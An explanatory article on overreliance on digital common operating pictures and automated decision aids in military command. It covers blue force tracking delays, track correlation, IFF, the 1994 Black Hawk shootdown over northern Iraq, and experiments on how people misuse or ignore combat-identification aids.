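# Overreliance on digital common operating pictures and automated decision aids in military command

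## What a common operating picture is and what overreliance means

A common operating picture (COP) is a shared digital display that shows where a military force believes friendly, enemy and other objects to be. Army headquarters, warships and air-defence units use one in some form, usually alongside decision aids, which are software that sorts, identifies, warns or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Overreliance means depending on these tools more than their reliability and the consequences of a mistake justify. A crew or staff may also make the opposite mistake and ignore a tool that is better than its own judgement.

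Official definitions of the COP differ on what is common. Militerm, the Estonian defence-terms database, gives two English definitions in its *COP* entry. One describes "a single identical display", and the other describes a picture "tailored to the user's requirements" and built on common data. ALSA, the US armed services' joint centre for tactical procedures, takes the second view. In its account, users share the information in the databases and apply filters to build the view they need. Two officers who both consult "the COP" may therefore be looking at different screens, because one officer's filters hide the aircraft or last night's sightings.

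### The headquarters before and after digital displays

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the officer running a shift in a US Army command post, known as the battle captain, had two sources of information, a radio and a telephone, according to *Assessing the Impact of Information Channels on the Understanding of Ground Truth* (Worthan, 2012), an Army major's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. A patrol radioed in what it had seen and a map reference. One person wrote the message down, and another drew a symbol on the map. The Army drafting course *Map Overlays* teaches soldiers to tape down the map, lay tracing paper over it and mark two grid references in opposite corners so that anyone can line the sheet up again. They then plot each standard military symbol with a coordinate scale and protractor. As a backup, a second command post listened to the same radio net and kept its own copy of the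 log and the situation map, according to the Army training text *Alternate Command Post*.

This picture was slow, and each headquarters had its own version. But someone had plotted each symbol and probably remembered who sent the report and how long ago. Plotting also gave people practice in working out a situation from fragmentary reports.

A 1996 trial put networked digital systems in US combat vehicles and brigade command posts. An officer from an American brigade in Afghanistan told Worthan that by 2011 a battle captain in its command post was monitoring a digital map, a friendly-position tracker, chat windows, e-mail, radio, secure telephones and two to eight video feeds. Because NATO allies could not see everything on the American network, the post also ran a NATO system, and the two systems showed different versions of the same battlefield. The post still kept wall charts up in case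 the power or the systems failed.

Some staffs still work the older way, with a map board and a radio. Marine Corps Gazette's *A New COC* (2020) opens with a battalion staff on exercise under a camouflage net. The radio operator repeats aloud a report that enemy rockets have just destroyed a sister battalion's main command post, so everyone in the headquarters hears the news at the same moment.

### The main kinds of tool

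Shared maps are the most familiar kind of common operating picture. For much of the Iraq and Afghanistan period, the US Army used Command Post of the Future, which *U.S. Army's Common Operating Picture Tool Continues to Evolve* (Jones-Bonbrest, 2012) describes as letting commanders in different places work on one map in real time.

Blue force tracking (BFT) supplies the friendly symbols on such a map by having units automatically report their own satellite-derived positions. Defense Update's *Common Operation Picture (COP)* describes an arrangement in which brigade intelligence staff prepare the enemy symbols and merge them with reports from higher headquarters. Friendly and enemy symbols can therefore look equally reliable on the screen even though they are based on quite different evidence.

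Identification aids suggest what a detected object is. They work on tracks, which are a system's records of individual objects, including each object's position, movement and assigned identity. The US Navy's AEGIS air-defence system can automatically assign an identity based on a track's location, speed, course and response to identification friend or foe (IFF). IFF is a coded radio query that can confirm that an object is friendly but not that it is hostile. Another AEGIS setting removes tracks from the operator's display when they meet preset criteria for false tracks, such as weather clutter.

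Recommendation software also ranks possible actions. In semi-automatic mode, the Army's Patriot missile system identifies threatening targets and ranks them by priority, and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call the semi-automatic mode management by consent and the automatic mode management by exception. The automatic mode barely counts as a decision aid, because the operator has only a veto.

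### Situation awareness, and why a shared display does not supply it

The usual definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. A staff officer who notices three enemy vehicle symbols on a road is at the first level. Recognising them as the scouts of a larger force is the second, and expecting that force at the bridge by dusk is the third. A display can help a great deal with the first level but much less with the other two, unless it includes software that interprets and predicts, in which case the staff must also judge that software's output.

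A model by Lawrence Shattuck and Nita Miller, which Worthan sets out, helps explain why officers can interpret the same display differently. It begins with everything true about the battlefield. Sensors detect part of that, and the display shows part of what they detect. The officer then notices part of what is on the display, gives it a meaning, and forms an expectation. A COP makes only the displayed part common to everybody. What each person notices, understands and expects depends on their orders, training and experience, and on temporary states such as fatigue and fear. One battalion commander can interpret a symbol as a feint while another interprets the same symbol as the main attack.

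People can also share an understanding of a situation with very little to look at. The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), recounts a morning in January 1991 when Lieutenant General Frederick Franks, commanding VII Corps in Saudi Arabia, heard over the radio that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border. Within seconds his aviation commander, who had overheard the report, radioed that he had alerted two attack-helicopter battalions. The commander of the nearest cavalry regiment called to say that he had already ordered a unit forward to make contact. Both men acted without being told to. The manual attributes this to training, teamwork and trust. The Army chose the episode to illustrate its doctrine, so it does not show how often radio-era headquarters did as well, but it does show that people who have practiced together enough can hold a common picture in their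 heads. The manual also says that shared databases speed up the passing of information but "cannot replace the personal contact that adds perspective".

### When reliance is excessive

Every modern headquarters relies on its tools, and mostly it should. To call reliance excessive one needs a standard, and the sensible one compares the value of checking an output with the price of the check. Let *p* be the probability that the output is right in the present conditions, *d* the probability that a check would catch it if it were wrong, *L* the loss from acting on the error, and *K* the cost of checking, including delay. Checking is worth while when

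(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *K*

In an invented example, a tracker shows a friendly company's position correctly 98 times in 100, and a radio call to check it takes five minutes and catches nine errors in ten. If the staff only wants to send the company fuel, and a wrong position would waste an hour of the convoy's time, the call saves an expected 0.02 × 0.9 × 60, or about one minute. That is less than the call takes, so the staff should trust the screen. If the staff wants to fire artillery near that position, an error could kill its own soldiers. Valuing that loss, very crudely, at 6,000 minutes raises the expected saving to 108 minutes, so skipping the call would be overreliance even though the tracker is just as reliable as before.

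No one works this out during a battle, and *p* is seldom known. It also changes with conditions. Automation tends to be brittle near the edge of the conditions its designers had in mind, as Cummings and colleagues point out, so a good peacetime record may be a poor guide to performance under heavy jamming. The value of *d* is also easy to overestimate. An officer who confirms a symbol on a second screen has not checked it independently if both screens draw on the same database.

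Time pressure can push the answer the other way, because *K* may be the ship when a missile is inbound. A 1991 Navy training manual warned AEGIS crews that the IFF equipment might well be faulty. It told them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that didn't reply, or to assume it was an enemy if time was short.

A disaster therefore does not by itself prove overreliance, though investigators who start from the disaster tend to forget this. A staff may have good reason to accept an output and still be unlucky, while another may trust a poor tool for months without harm.

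### Bias, inattention, aversion and lost skill

People use "overreliance" loosely for several different failings, which need different remedies.

*Automation bias* is giving an automated output more weight than its reliability justifies. It causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong automated advice. For example, the tracker shows a friendly company north of the river, but a scout reports by radio that it is on the south bank. The battle captain believes the tracker and clears artillery to fire south. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, an enemy column crosses the boundary, but the software has discarded its track as clutter. An outpost phones in, worried, and the night shift does not act on the call because no alarm has sounded.

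*Reduced monitoring* begins before there is any error to miss. For example, a watch officer who checked the age of every symbol every 15 minutes on Monday has stopped by Friday, having found nothing wrong all week. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats this drop in vigilance as part of automation bias. It is useful to distinguish the two, because the officer has stopped collecting evidence but has not yet weighed any of it wrongly. Stopping is not foolish after a long run without errors, which makes the habit hard to train away.

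*Algorithm aversion* is the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. For example, a targeting cell might go back to working from its own list after one embarrassing false alarm from its ranking software, even though the software had the better record over the month. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS *Vincennes* as a real case of bias against automation. Its crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after reporting that it was descending, when AEGIS showed it climbing. The example is imperfect because the crew may have misread the display under stress rather than distrusted it.

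*Loss of skill* becomes visible only when the tool stops working. For example, three lieutenants whose screens go dark might find that they cannot plot incoming radio reports on paper fast enough. Return-to-manual performance is how well people carry out a task unaided after the automation that did it has failed. Cummings and colleagues list the decay of manual and mental skill among the drawbacks of automating too much, along with the time it takes to diagnose a failure and take over.

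Skill loss fits awkwardly with the standard above. A staff can be right to trust its display every day of a deployment and still be helpless without it by the end, because the harm from missed practice builds up over many decisions. Only the organisation that sets the training can measure that harm. Some staffs may also never have had the skill. Engel (1999), in *The Role of Battle Captains in Brigade and Battalion Tactical Operations Centers*, found that the battle captain had no authorised post in a unit's establishment and next to no doctrine. Battle captains learned the job by doing it, under seniors who were usually too busy to teach. He cites earlier Army research in which 59 per cent of armour and infantry officers went to staff jobs before taking the advanced course meant to prepare them. Any comparison with paper-era staffs should take into account that many of them were improvising.

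### The case for the tools

The most obvious advantage is speed. A position that was once radioed in by voice, written on a message pad and then plotted by hand now appears on every connected map within moments. There may be no time for a slower process against a ballistic missile, which is one reason Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode.

A common operating picture also improves coordination. Two battalions heading for the same bridge can see each other approaching and agree on who crosses first. Without the display, their headquarters would have to compare two sets of radio reports to notice the conflict. Artillery staffs can see that a friendly unit has strayed over a boundary before they fire across it. Reducing such conflicts and deaths from friendly fire was among the strongest hopes for blue force tracking.

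Advocates of what the Pentagon called network-centric warfare went further. They borrowed Metcalfe's law, which says that a network's value grows with the square of the number of its users, so a network with ten times the users has a hundred times the value. The square roughly counts the possible connections between users. It doesn't measure whether the information sent over those connections is true, and a false track reaches all those users just as fast as a good one.

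Working without automation also has dangers. Cummings and colleagues list overloaded memory, inconsistent decisions, and reliance on rough guesses under pressure. Worthan's small experiment also found no advantage in the older, two-source workstation. Twelve officers followed simulated battles using either two sources or six, with the same total amount of information. They understood the battle about equally well both ways, but found it harder to work with two sources.

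A fair judgement of any of these tools therefore has to rest on three questions, which neither nostalgia for the map board nor a list of accidents can settle. When the tool is right, do its users do better than they would have without it? When it is wrong, does anyone notice in time to matter? Can the staff still work out the situation when the feed is lost? A tool may do well on the first question and badly on the last, because the work it takes over in normal use is work that would have kept its users in practice. Commanders have to plan for losing the feed, since ADP 6-0 instructs them to assume that the enemy or the conditions will disrupt their communications.

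## How the digital picture is assembled and where errors enter

A staff needs to know how a symbol reached the screen to judge whether it needs checking. The symbol for an American tank company driving into Iraq in March 2003, for example, started as a position from a satellite-navigation receiver in one of the company's vehicles. A terminal sent that position over a network, a computer matched it to an existing track or opened a new one, and software drew a blue icon on other people's maps. Somebody then had to notice the icon and read it correctly. Errors can enter at every step, often without changing how the icon looks.

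### Reporting and transmission

The Army's main blue force tracking system in the 2003 invasion was Force XXI Battle Command Brigade and Below (FBCB2). The positions its vehicle-mounted sets reported were usually accurate when sent, but an icon showed only where the set was, not the area its unit covered. According to the Office of Force Transformation's *A Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), a Pentagon study of American and British units in the campaign, the British had 47 sets for 34,000 troops, about one for every 720. Outside one armoured brigade, the sets generally went no lower than the headquarters of a battlegroup, a force of several hundred soldiers. One icon could therefore stand for companies spread over several kilometres of desert. If the commander drove to the rear for a conference, the icon moved too. A supply convoy without a set did not appear.

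American units also had fewer sets than they wanted. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the US Army's V Corps in the invasion, told Congress that there had been too little time to make more sets and that the satellites lacked the capacity to serve them, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Better "Blue Force" Tracking* (2004).

*Keeping Track Of the Blue Force*, an article from AFCEA, an American military communications association, describes how a vehicle's position went by satellite to a data centre, which combined it with other reports and sent the result back by satellite to every connected map. A Marine Corps network instead relied on line-of-sight radio towers, and fast-moving troops often moved out of its range. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, the US military tried as many as nine tracking systems in that war, and many of them could not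 exchange data. A Marine company with a working tracking set might therefore be missing from the map of the Army company beside it.

When a vehicle's data link fails, the map keeps showing the vehicle's last reported position. Unless the software fades the icon or displays the age of the report, a vehicle that has lost its link looks the same as one that has parked.

### How far a vehicle can be from its icon

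If the original position was accurate, the error can be no greater than the vehicle's speed multiplied by the age of the report:

error ≤ speed × age

If a vehicle is travelling at 40 km/h and its last position report is five minutes old, it may be about 3.3 km from its icon on the map. Two such vehicles driving towards each other may be about 6.7 km closer together than the map shows.

FBCB2 normally did better than this. In 2003 a set reported every five minutes or whenever the vehicle had moved 800 metres, according to the Office of Force Transformation. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers 800 metres in 72 seconds, so it would report well before five minutes had passed. The five-minute rule matters only below 9.6 km/h, or when the distance reports fail to get through.

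The network then added more delay. Troops found that their own positions updated on the map within 10 to 15 seconds, but other friendly units' positions took several minutes. If "several" means three, a position report could be over four minutes old before the next one replaced it. Some special forces soldiers carried a separate beacon that reported every five to ten minutes. The table applies the same calculation to each case.

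| Report in use around 2003 | Greatest age | Greatest error at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle's own position on the map | 10–15 seconds | 110–170 m |
| FBCB2, 800-metre rule, no network delay | 72 seconds | 800 m |
| FBCB2, 800-metre rule, three-minute network delay | 4 minutes 12 seconds | 2.8 km |
| FBCB2, five-minute rule only, no network delay | 5 minutes | 3.3 km |
| Special forces beacon, no network delay | 5–10 minutes | 3.3–6.7 km |

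A soldier walking at 5 km/h would be at most about 830 metres from the position in a ten-minute-old beacon report, which is accurate enough for arranging a pick-up but not for clearing artillery fire. The error is largest in a fast advance, when a headquarters is least able to keep up by radio. A network that delivered a report every ten seconds would reduce the error to about 110 metres for a vehicle moving at 40 km/h, but only while the link worked.

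### Matching reports to tracks

A report that includes a unit's name is easy to match to that unit on the map. A radar contact has no name, so the computer has to decide whether it belongs to an object already on the map, a process engineers call track correlation. The computer predicts where each existing track should be by now and draws a boundary, or gate, around that point. If the new contact falls inside the gate, the computer updates the track. Otherwise, it starts a new one.

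Suppose a helicopter flies east at 240 km/h and the radar loses it for 30 seconds. The computer predicts that it will reappear 2 km further east. If the helicopter turned south when the radar lost it, it is actually about 2.8 km from the predicted point. With a 1 km gate, the computer opens a second track for the same helicopter, while the old track continues east with no aircraft there. A 3 km gate would keep the helicopter on its original track, but the computer might also match a different aircraft to that track and give it the helicopter's identity. Such a mismatch can label an enemy as friendly or a friend as an enemy. Designers can adjust the gate to reduce either duplicate tracks or wrong matches, but reducing one usually increases the other.

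Link 16, the radio network that NATO ships, aircraft and air-defence units use to share tracks, adds a second round of matching. Its terminals keep a common clock that divides each second into 128 slots, and each terminal transmits in its own slots and listens in the rest. It sends its position, its identity and tracks from its sensors in a fixed message format. To avoid duplicate tracks, the unit with the best data on an object normally reports it under a shared track number, and other units that hold the same object do not report it. This works only if they recognise it as the same object. A ship whose own position is wrong by 3 km will place every radar contact 3 km out, and may report a second aircraft where there is only one.

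In the early 2000s, the Army's ground map and the air picture were still largely separate. AFCEA describes engineers testing a direct Link 16 connection between blue force tracking and radar aircraft.

### Friendly icons, enemy icons and empty space

Friendly forces share their positions with the system. Enemy forces try to stay hidden, so somebody has to detect an enemy vehicle, recognise it, report it and enter it on the map. In 2003 soldiers had to enter enemy positions in FBCB2 by hand, so the screens rarely showed any, according to the Air & Space Forces Association. AFCEA lists "Where is the enemy?" among the questions that the system answered, which overstates how much it showed about enemy forces.

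Each new report from a friendly unit corrects the position of its icon, but an enemy icon stays where it is unless someone finds the vehicle again. A column that a scout saw at a crossroads at dawn could be 80 km away two hours later, while its red symbol is still at the crossroads.

An empty patch of map is even harder to interpret. Scouts may have searched the area and found nobody, or no one may have looked. A drone may have passed over a camouflaged position without detecting it, a report may be waiting for a busy operator to type it in, or a friendly unit there may not have a tracking set. To tell these cases apart, a staff needs a record of where and when its patrols and sensors have looked, which a map of icons does not provide.

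### Identification friend or foe

An interrogator sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and a transponder on the other aircraft answers it. If the reply is valid, the interrogator's display marks that aircraft as friendly.

In 1994, American military aircraft used four types of electronic identification signal, called modes. Mode I was a general signal with 32 possible codes. Mode II identified the individual aircraft and had 4,096 possible codes. Mode III also covered civilian aircraft and was not secure. Mode IV was encrypted and the most trustworthy, but it required both aircraft to have compatible codes loaded.

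A target that does not reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is only unknown, and some other method must identify the enemies, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for Congress. A friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its crew has set the wrong code or because a hill blocks the signal. Replies from two aircraft close together can garble each other. The equipment sending the signal may also be faulty. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* had data link and IFF faults before it shot down an American fighter in 2024.

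An aircraft that fails to answer an identification query is much less likely to be an enemy when nearly all the aircraft in the area are friendly. Suppose 95 of 100 aircraft are friendly, five are enemy, and 5 per cent of friends fail to answer. A crew that queries them all will get no answer from about five friends and five enemies, so a silent aircraft is equally likely to be either. If half the aircraft were enemy, about 95 per cent of the silent ones would be enemies. Querying again helps if a hill blocked the first signal, but not if the pilot has the wrong code loaded.

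### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Hinds, a Russian-built helicopter. An American AWACS radar aircraft was supposed to be tracking and directing both the fighters and the helicopters. An Air Force board investigated, and *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, later corrected parts of the board's account.

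The AWACS crew identified the helicopters correctly at first. According to *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* by Leveson, Allen and Storey, the pilots checked in by radio and the surveillance officer labelled their track. After landing at the town of Zakhu and taking off again, the pilots told the en route controller, who handled traffic to and from the zone, that they were bound for "Lima". This was the code name for Irbil, deep inside the zone. The controller resumed the track but did not look up the name, and assumed that the helicopters would stay near the edge of the zone. Controllers in his post also customarily kept helicopters instead of handing them over to the controller for the zone, so the zone's controller did not know they were there.

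Then the helicopters entered mountainous terrain, and their radar and IFF returns faded. The AWACS computer kept moving their track at the last known speed and direction, but the letter H that marked it as a helicopter disappeared. At one point the H was on the display but not attached to any track. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about it. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

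At the court martial that acquitted him, the senior director said the crew had dropped the symbol because they assumed the helicopters had landed somewhere. They were also sending their picture live to commanders on the ground, and did not want to send a position they could not vouch for. That worry was reasonable, but deleting the symbol removed the crew's visual reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone. A symbol marked "last seen here, position uncertain" would have kept the reminder without presenting the position as current.

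The F-15 pilots did not know about the helicopter flight. Their daily schedule listed the helicopters' times only "as required". When the lead pilot picked up slow contacts on radar, he queried them by IFF (identification friend or foe). The helicopters had the Mode I code for flights outside the zone, and the board's president, Major General James Andrus, blamed this for the lack of a Mode I reply. GAO disagreed, because at the settings the pilot said he had used, his equipment should have displayed any Mode I or II reply, whatever the code.

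The lead pilot received a friendly response on Mode IV for about a second and then nothing. In an opinion that GAO reprinted, Andrus listed possible causes, including a wrong setting in the fighters, garbled replies and mountains blocking the signal. Nobody has established the cause. The lead pilot had forgotten to turn on his cockpit tape, and his account of the queries changed between the day of the shootdown and his later testimony.

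Meanwhile, the AWACS was receiving replies from the same helicopters. A replay of its tapes showed friendly Mode I and II returns beginning about seven minutes before the shootdown, intermittent at first, then more frequent, and then continuous for two minutes. In the final two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screen to tell apart. The mission crew commander, the senior director and both controllers had access to these returns, but Andrus found no evidence that any of them had noticed them. The F-15 pilots twice radioed reports of unknown contacts, but no one told them about the Black Hawks.

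The correct identity reached the AWACS screens but went no further, partly because the crew was confused about who was responsible. The surveillance crew said they were responsible only for tracks south of the zone, while the controllers said surveillance handled unknown aircraft everywhere. Leveson and colleagues point out that it was also the crew's first day working together.

After getting no IFF reply, each pilot flew one fast pass to look at the helicopters before firing. The lead pilot had them in view for three or four seconds. He told GAO that he assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. His wingman radioed "tally two", which he later said meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement. The expectation that no friendly aircraft were in the area probably contributed as much to the misidentification as the missing IFF reply. Another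 check would have carried little risk. The helicopters posed no threat, and the mission director said the fighters had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and still catch them before they left the zone.

Commanders began making changes the next day. They put helicopter flight times on the daily schedule and required spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode IV worked before it entered the zone. They also had crews paint white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades and install radios that could reach the fighters. The schedule, the radios and the stripes each gave fighter pilots a way to recognise a Black Hawk without an IFF reply or an AWACS warning.

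## Experiments on when people follow a wrong aid or ignore a right one

The F-15 pilots over northern Iraq fired on helicopters that had not given a steady IFF reply. How much a missing reply should count depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby and how bad each possible mistake would be. The same two factors determine whether a volunteer in a laboratory has trusted an identification aid too much.

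### When silence justifies firing

Suppose a contact must be either a friend or an enemy, and let *h* be the probability that it is an enemy. Call the cost of hitting a friend *F* and the cost of sparing an enemy *E*. Firing then has an expected cost of (1 − *h*) × *F*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *h* × *E*. Firing is the better choice when

*h* / (1 − *h*) > *F* / *E*

The left side is the odds that the contact is hostile. A crew that considers killing a friend five times as bad as letting an enemy go should fire only at odds better than five to one, or when it is more than 83 per cent sure.

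A crew might have an aid that gets a reply from 90 per cent of friends and, because enemies sometimes fake the signal, from 1 per cent of enemies. If half of 1,000 contacts are friends, 50 friends and 495 enemies stay silent, so a silent contact has about a 9 per cent chance of being a friend. With the same aid, if 900 of the 1,000 are friends, 90 friends and 99 enemies stay silent, and the chance rises to about 48 per cent.

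| Friends among all contacts | Chance that a silent contact is a friend | Odds that it is hostile | Fire, if hitting a friend is five times as bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 89 to 1 | Yes |
| 50% | 9% | 9.9 to 1 | Yes |
| 75% | 23% | 3.3 to 1 | No |
| 90% | 48% | 1.1 to 1 | No |

A crew that learned at the front to treat no reply as a sign of an enemy could do the same in a rear area and kill nearly as many friendly forces as enemy forces.

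More evidence can justify firing. If 90 per cent of enemies and 10 per cent of friends look hostile through binoculars, the odds that a hostile-looking contact is an enemy are nine times what they were before the look. Where nine in ten contacts are friends, that raises the odds after silence from 1.1:1 to 9.9:1, and the crew may fire. This works only if the look is independent of everything else. The F-15 pilots' fast pass was not independent, because they already expected the helicopters to be Iraqi.

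The rule simplifies real engagements. Civilians don't answer an IFF query either, so any who are present should be counted with the friends. Sparing an enemy is also worse when the contact may shoot first. Nobody can put exact figures on *F* and *E*, but anyone who calls a shot reckless or a crew timid has assumed a ratio between them.

### How researchers score trust in an aid

In 1997 the automation researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used the word *misuse* for relying on automation too much and *disuse* for relying on it too little. These correspond roughly to automation bias and algorithm aversion. Experimenters usually count following a wrong aid as misuse and overruling a right one as disuse. Scoring by results is easy, but it is unfair to participants, who did not know at the time whether the aid was right.

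Some studies use two further measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let *H* be the share of enemies that a person shoots and *A* the share of friends. The function *z* turns each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Then

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*A*)

readiness to fire = ½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*A*)]

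Textbooks usually put a minus sign in front of the second formula. Without it, a positive number means a person who leans towards firing.

A soldier who shoots 90 per cent of enemies and 10 per cent of friends is as good at telling friend from enemy as one who shoots 97 per cent of enemies and 25 per cent of friends, because both have a sensitivity of about 2.6. They differ in their readiness to fire, which is zero for the first soldier and 0.6 for the second. Better eyesight or a better aid ought to raise sensitivity, while a frightening briefing or a change in the rules of engagement might change only the readiness to fire.

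### Aids that are often wrong

Dzindolet et al. (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. The students had to say whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier, with or without an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Misuse (following the aid when it was wrong) was more common than disuse (ignoring it when it was right), at 27 per cent against 13 per cent, however reliable the aid was.

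The result for the least accurate aid is the most worrying. It was right 60 per cent of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss, and a student who could spot the soldiers on 80 per cent of the slides would have done better to ignore it. But a student who saw only bushes had little else to go on, so some of what the experiment counted as misuse was probably sensible guessing.

A higher rate of misuse also need not mean that misuse causes more of the mistakes, because a good aid is right much more often than it is wrong. The 90 per cent aid was wrong on about 23 of the 226 slides and right on about 203. If the two percentages are shares of the slides on which each mistake was possible, and they apply equally to every aid, people would have made about six errors by following this aid and 26 by overruling it. For the 60 per cent aid, the figures would be about 24 and 18.

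In the autumn of 2002, the US Army ran an experiment at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland that was closer to combat than showing slides to students. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from M16 rifles at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Friendly targets had standard Army camouflage, and enemy targets had a Vietnam-era tiger-stripe pattern. Each run had five friendly targets and ten enemy ones, and each target stayed up for three or four seconds unless a bullet hit it.

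In some runs the soldier could press a switch on the rifle to query the target, and a voice in a headset answered "friend" or "unknown". One version of the aid recognised every friend. A weaker version recognised three of the five and answered "unknown" for the other two, as a real device would if a friend's transponder had a flat battery. Neither version answered "friend" for an enemy. Before each run, the experimenter told the soldiers which version they had. The soldiers also wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light, with the darkest close to dusk.

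Each figure in the table is the number of friendly targets that the twelve soldiers shot, out of 60.

| Aid | Clear goggles (75%) | Dark goggles (10%) | Very dark goggles (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 22 | 41 |
| Recognises three friends in five | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Recognises every friend | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the weaker aid more than halved the shooting of friends when soldiers wore the clearest or the darkest goggles. It did not make them miss more enemies; about one in ten escaped in every condition. Querying a target took 1.9 seconds on average, but the soldiers fired their first shot at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 without one, so they apparently made up the time by deciding faster.

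The experimenter attributed the shooting of friends by soldiers in very dark goggles to misuse of the weaker aid. The soldiers said that they relied more on the aid as their view got worse, but the counts only weakly support this explanation. No one with the weaker aid shot more than two friends in a run, which suggests that the soldiers held their fire when they heard "friend" and shot only friends the aid had labelled "unknown". If so, soldiers in clear goggles shot 38 per cent of the 24 friends labelled "unknown", compared with 33 per cent of all friends when they had no aid. With 24 such targets for each of the other types of goggles, the figures were 50 and 37 per cent in dark goggles and 71 and 68 per cent in very dark ones. A wrong "unknown" therefore put a friend in only slightly more danger than having no aid did, and twelve soldiers are too few to show whether even that difference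 is real.

The soldiers also had some reason to shoot. Once the weaker aid had identified three friends, the remaining 12 targets were ten enemies and two friends, so the odds that an "unknown" was hostile were five to one. A soldier who could see almost nothing was right to fire unless hitting a friend was at least five times as bad as missing an enemy. The orders were to shoot every enemy on sight and keep hits on friends to a minimum, but they did not specify how much worse one error was than the other. On a real battlefield, most people would consider hitting a friend much more than five times as bad and would want these soldiers to hold their fire.

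### Late positions on a friendly-force map

The Aberdeen device gave the soldier information about one target, whereas a blue force tracking map shows the positions of friendly forces and the soldier has to work out whether the figure ahead is one of them. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested both kinds of aid at a Canadian defence laboratory in Toronto.

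The 24 volunteers, laboratory staff and students, played riflemen guarding a checkpoint in a modified version of the computer game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Figures came into view one at a time. Players could tell friend from enemy by the figure's uniform, weapon and walk, and by whether it was aiming. Friends and enemies used the same routes, so players could not tell them apart by route. Every volunteer did the task three ways: unaided, with an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) box on the rifle that showed a blue light for a friend, and with a handheld map that showed friends as blue dots.

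The players shot more enemies and fewer friends with either aid than without one, and the two aids worked about equally well. Players leaned towards holding fire when unaided, had almost no lean either way with the rifle IFF, and leaned slightly towards shooting with the map.

The instructions probably contributed to this. People in earlier pilot studies had worried so much about hitting friends that they were slow to shoot at anybody, so Bryant and Smith told their volunteers that enemies who got past the checkpoint would attack an orphanage. The story made sparing an enemy a more serious error under the firing rule, and how often people fire in such a game depends partly on what the experimenter tells them.

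A second experiment, with 24 volunteers, used only the map. The dots showed friends' positions live in the first block of trials, lagged by ten seconds in the second and third, and were live again in the last. Nobody told the players about the lag until the third block. The players shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies in every block. They shot significantly more friends in both lagging blocks than in either live one, and the warning made no measurable difference.

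On a live map, a figure standing where there is no dot is almost certainly an enemy. But a soldier walking at 5 km/h covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, so when the map lags by that much, every friend on the move is also somewhere the map shows no dot. The missing dot had therefore lost most of its value as a sign of an enemy, yet the players seem to have relied on it much as before. Ten seconds is short compared with the delays of 2003, and planners of real exercises have used it as a target for timely updates.

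Measured sensitivity did not fall significantly in the lagging blocks, and Bryant and Smith attributed the change to a greater readiness to fire. But people who shoot more friends without shooting noticeably more enemies have normally become worse at telling them apart, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a fall in sensitivity. The value of the warning is also uncertain, because the warned block always came after one in which players had unknowingly grown used to the lag. No one played without a map, so the experiment did not test whether a late map is worse than none.

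People can become more careful when evidence gets weaker. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, used the same sort of game but varied the appearance and behaviour of the figures, so that a friend might lack one of the usual signs. The players remained equally good at telling friends from enemies, but they demanded much stronger evidence before firing when friends became unpredictable, and slightly weaker evidence when enemies did.

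Players held back when friendly soldiers wore odd uniforms and fired more when the map was delayed. One likely reason is that players can see an odd uniform on the target as they decide whether to fire, while a ten-second-old dot on the map looks the same as a current one. If so, a symbol that visibly fades or spreads out as its report ages will help more than telling soldiers about the delay during training.

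The effect of an inaccurate map also depends on how it is used. In *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers* (Ho, Tombu and colleagues, 2019), 36 people each led an infantry section (about eight to ten soldiers) through a computer simulation to find and support a friendly force under attack. They had accurate tracking of friendly forces, inaccurate tracking or none. People with tracking looked at their maps more often and engaged the enemy sooner. Other measures of performance did not differ significantly, and inaccurate tracking did no detectable harm.

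This does not contradict the Toronto checkpoint result. A section leader who walks towards a dot that is misplaced by 30 metres will see the friendly force on the way and still find it, but a rifleman deciding about a single figure cannot tolerate an error that large.

In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues had people command a group giving supporting fire during hastily planned attacks. Each mission included an event that could affect the decision to attack, and people with tracking noticed these events more accurately. Accurate tracking also led to faster decisions in some conditions, but not to better ones. Afterwards, people could place friendly forces on a map equally well whether or not the tracking had been accurate, though they felt more confident when it had been. Three augmented-reality displays, which overlay symbols on the user's view of the scene, did no better than the ordinary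 map.

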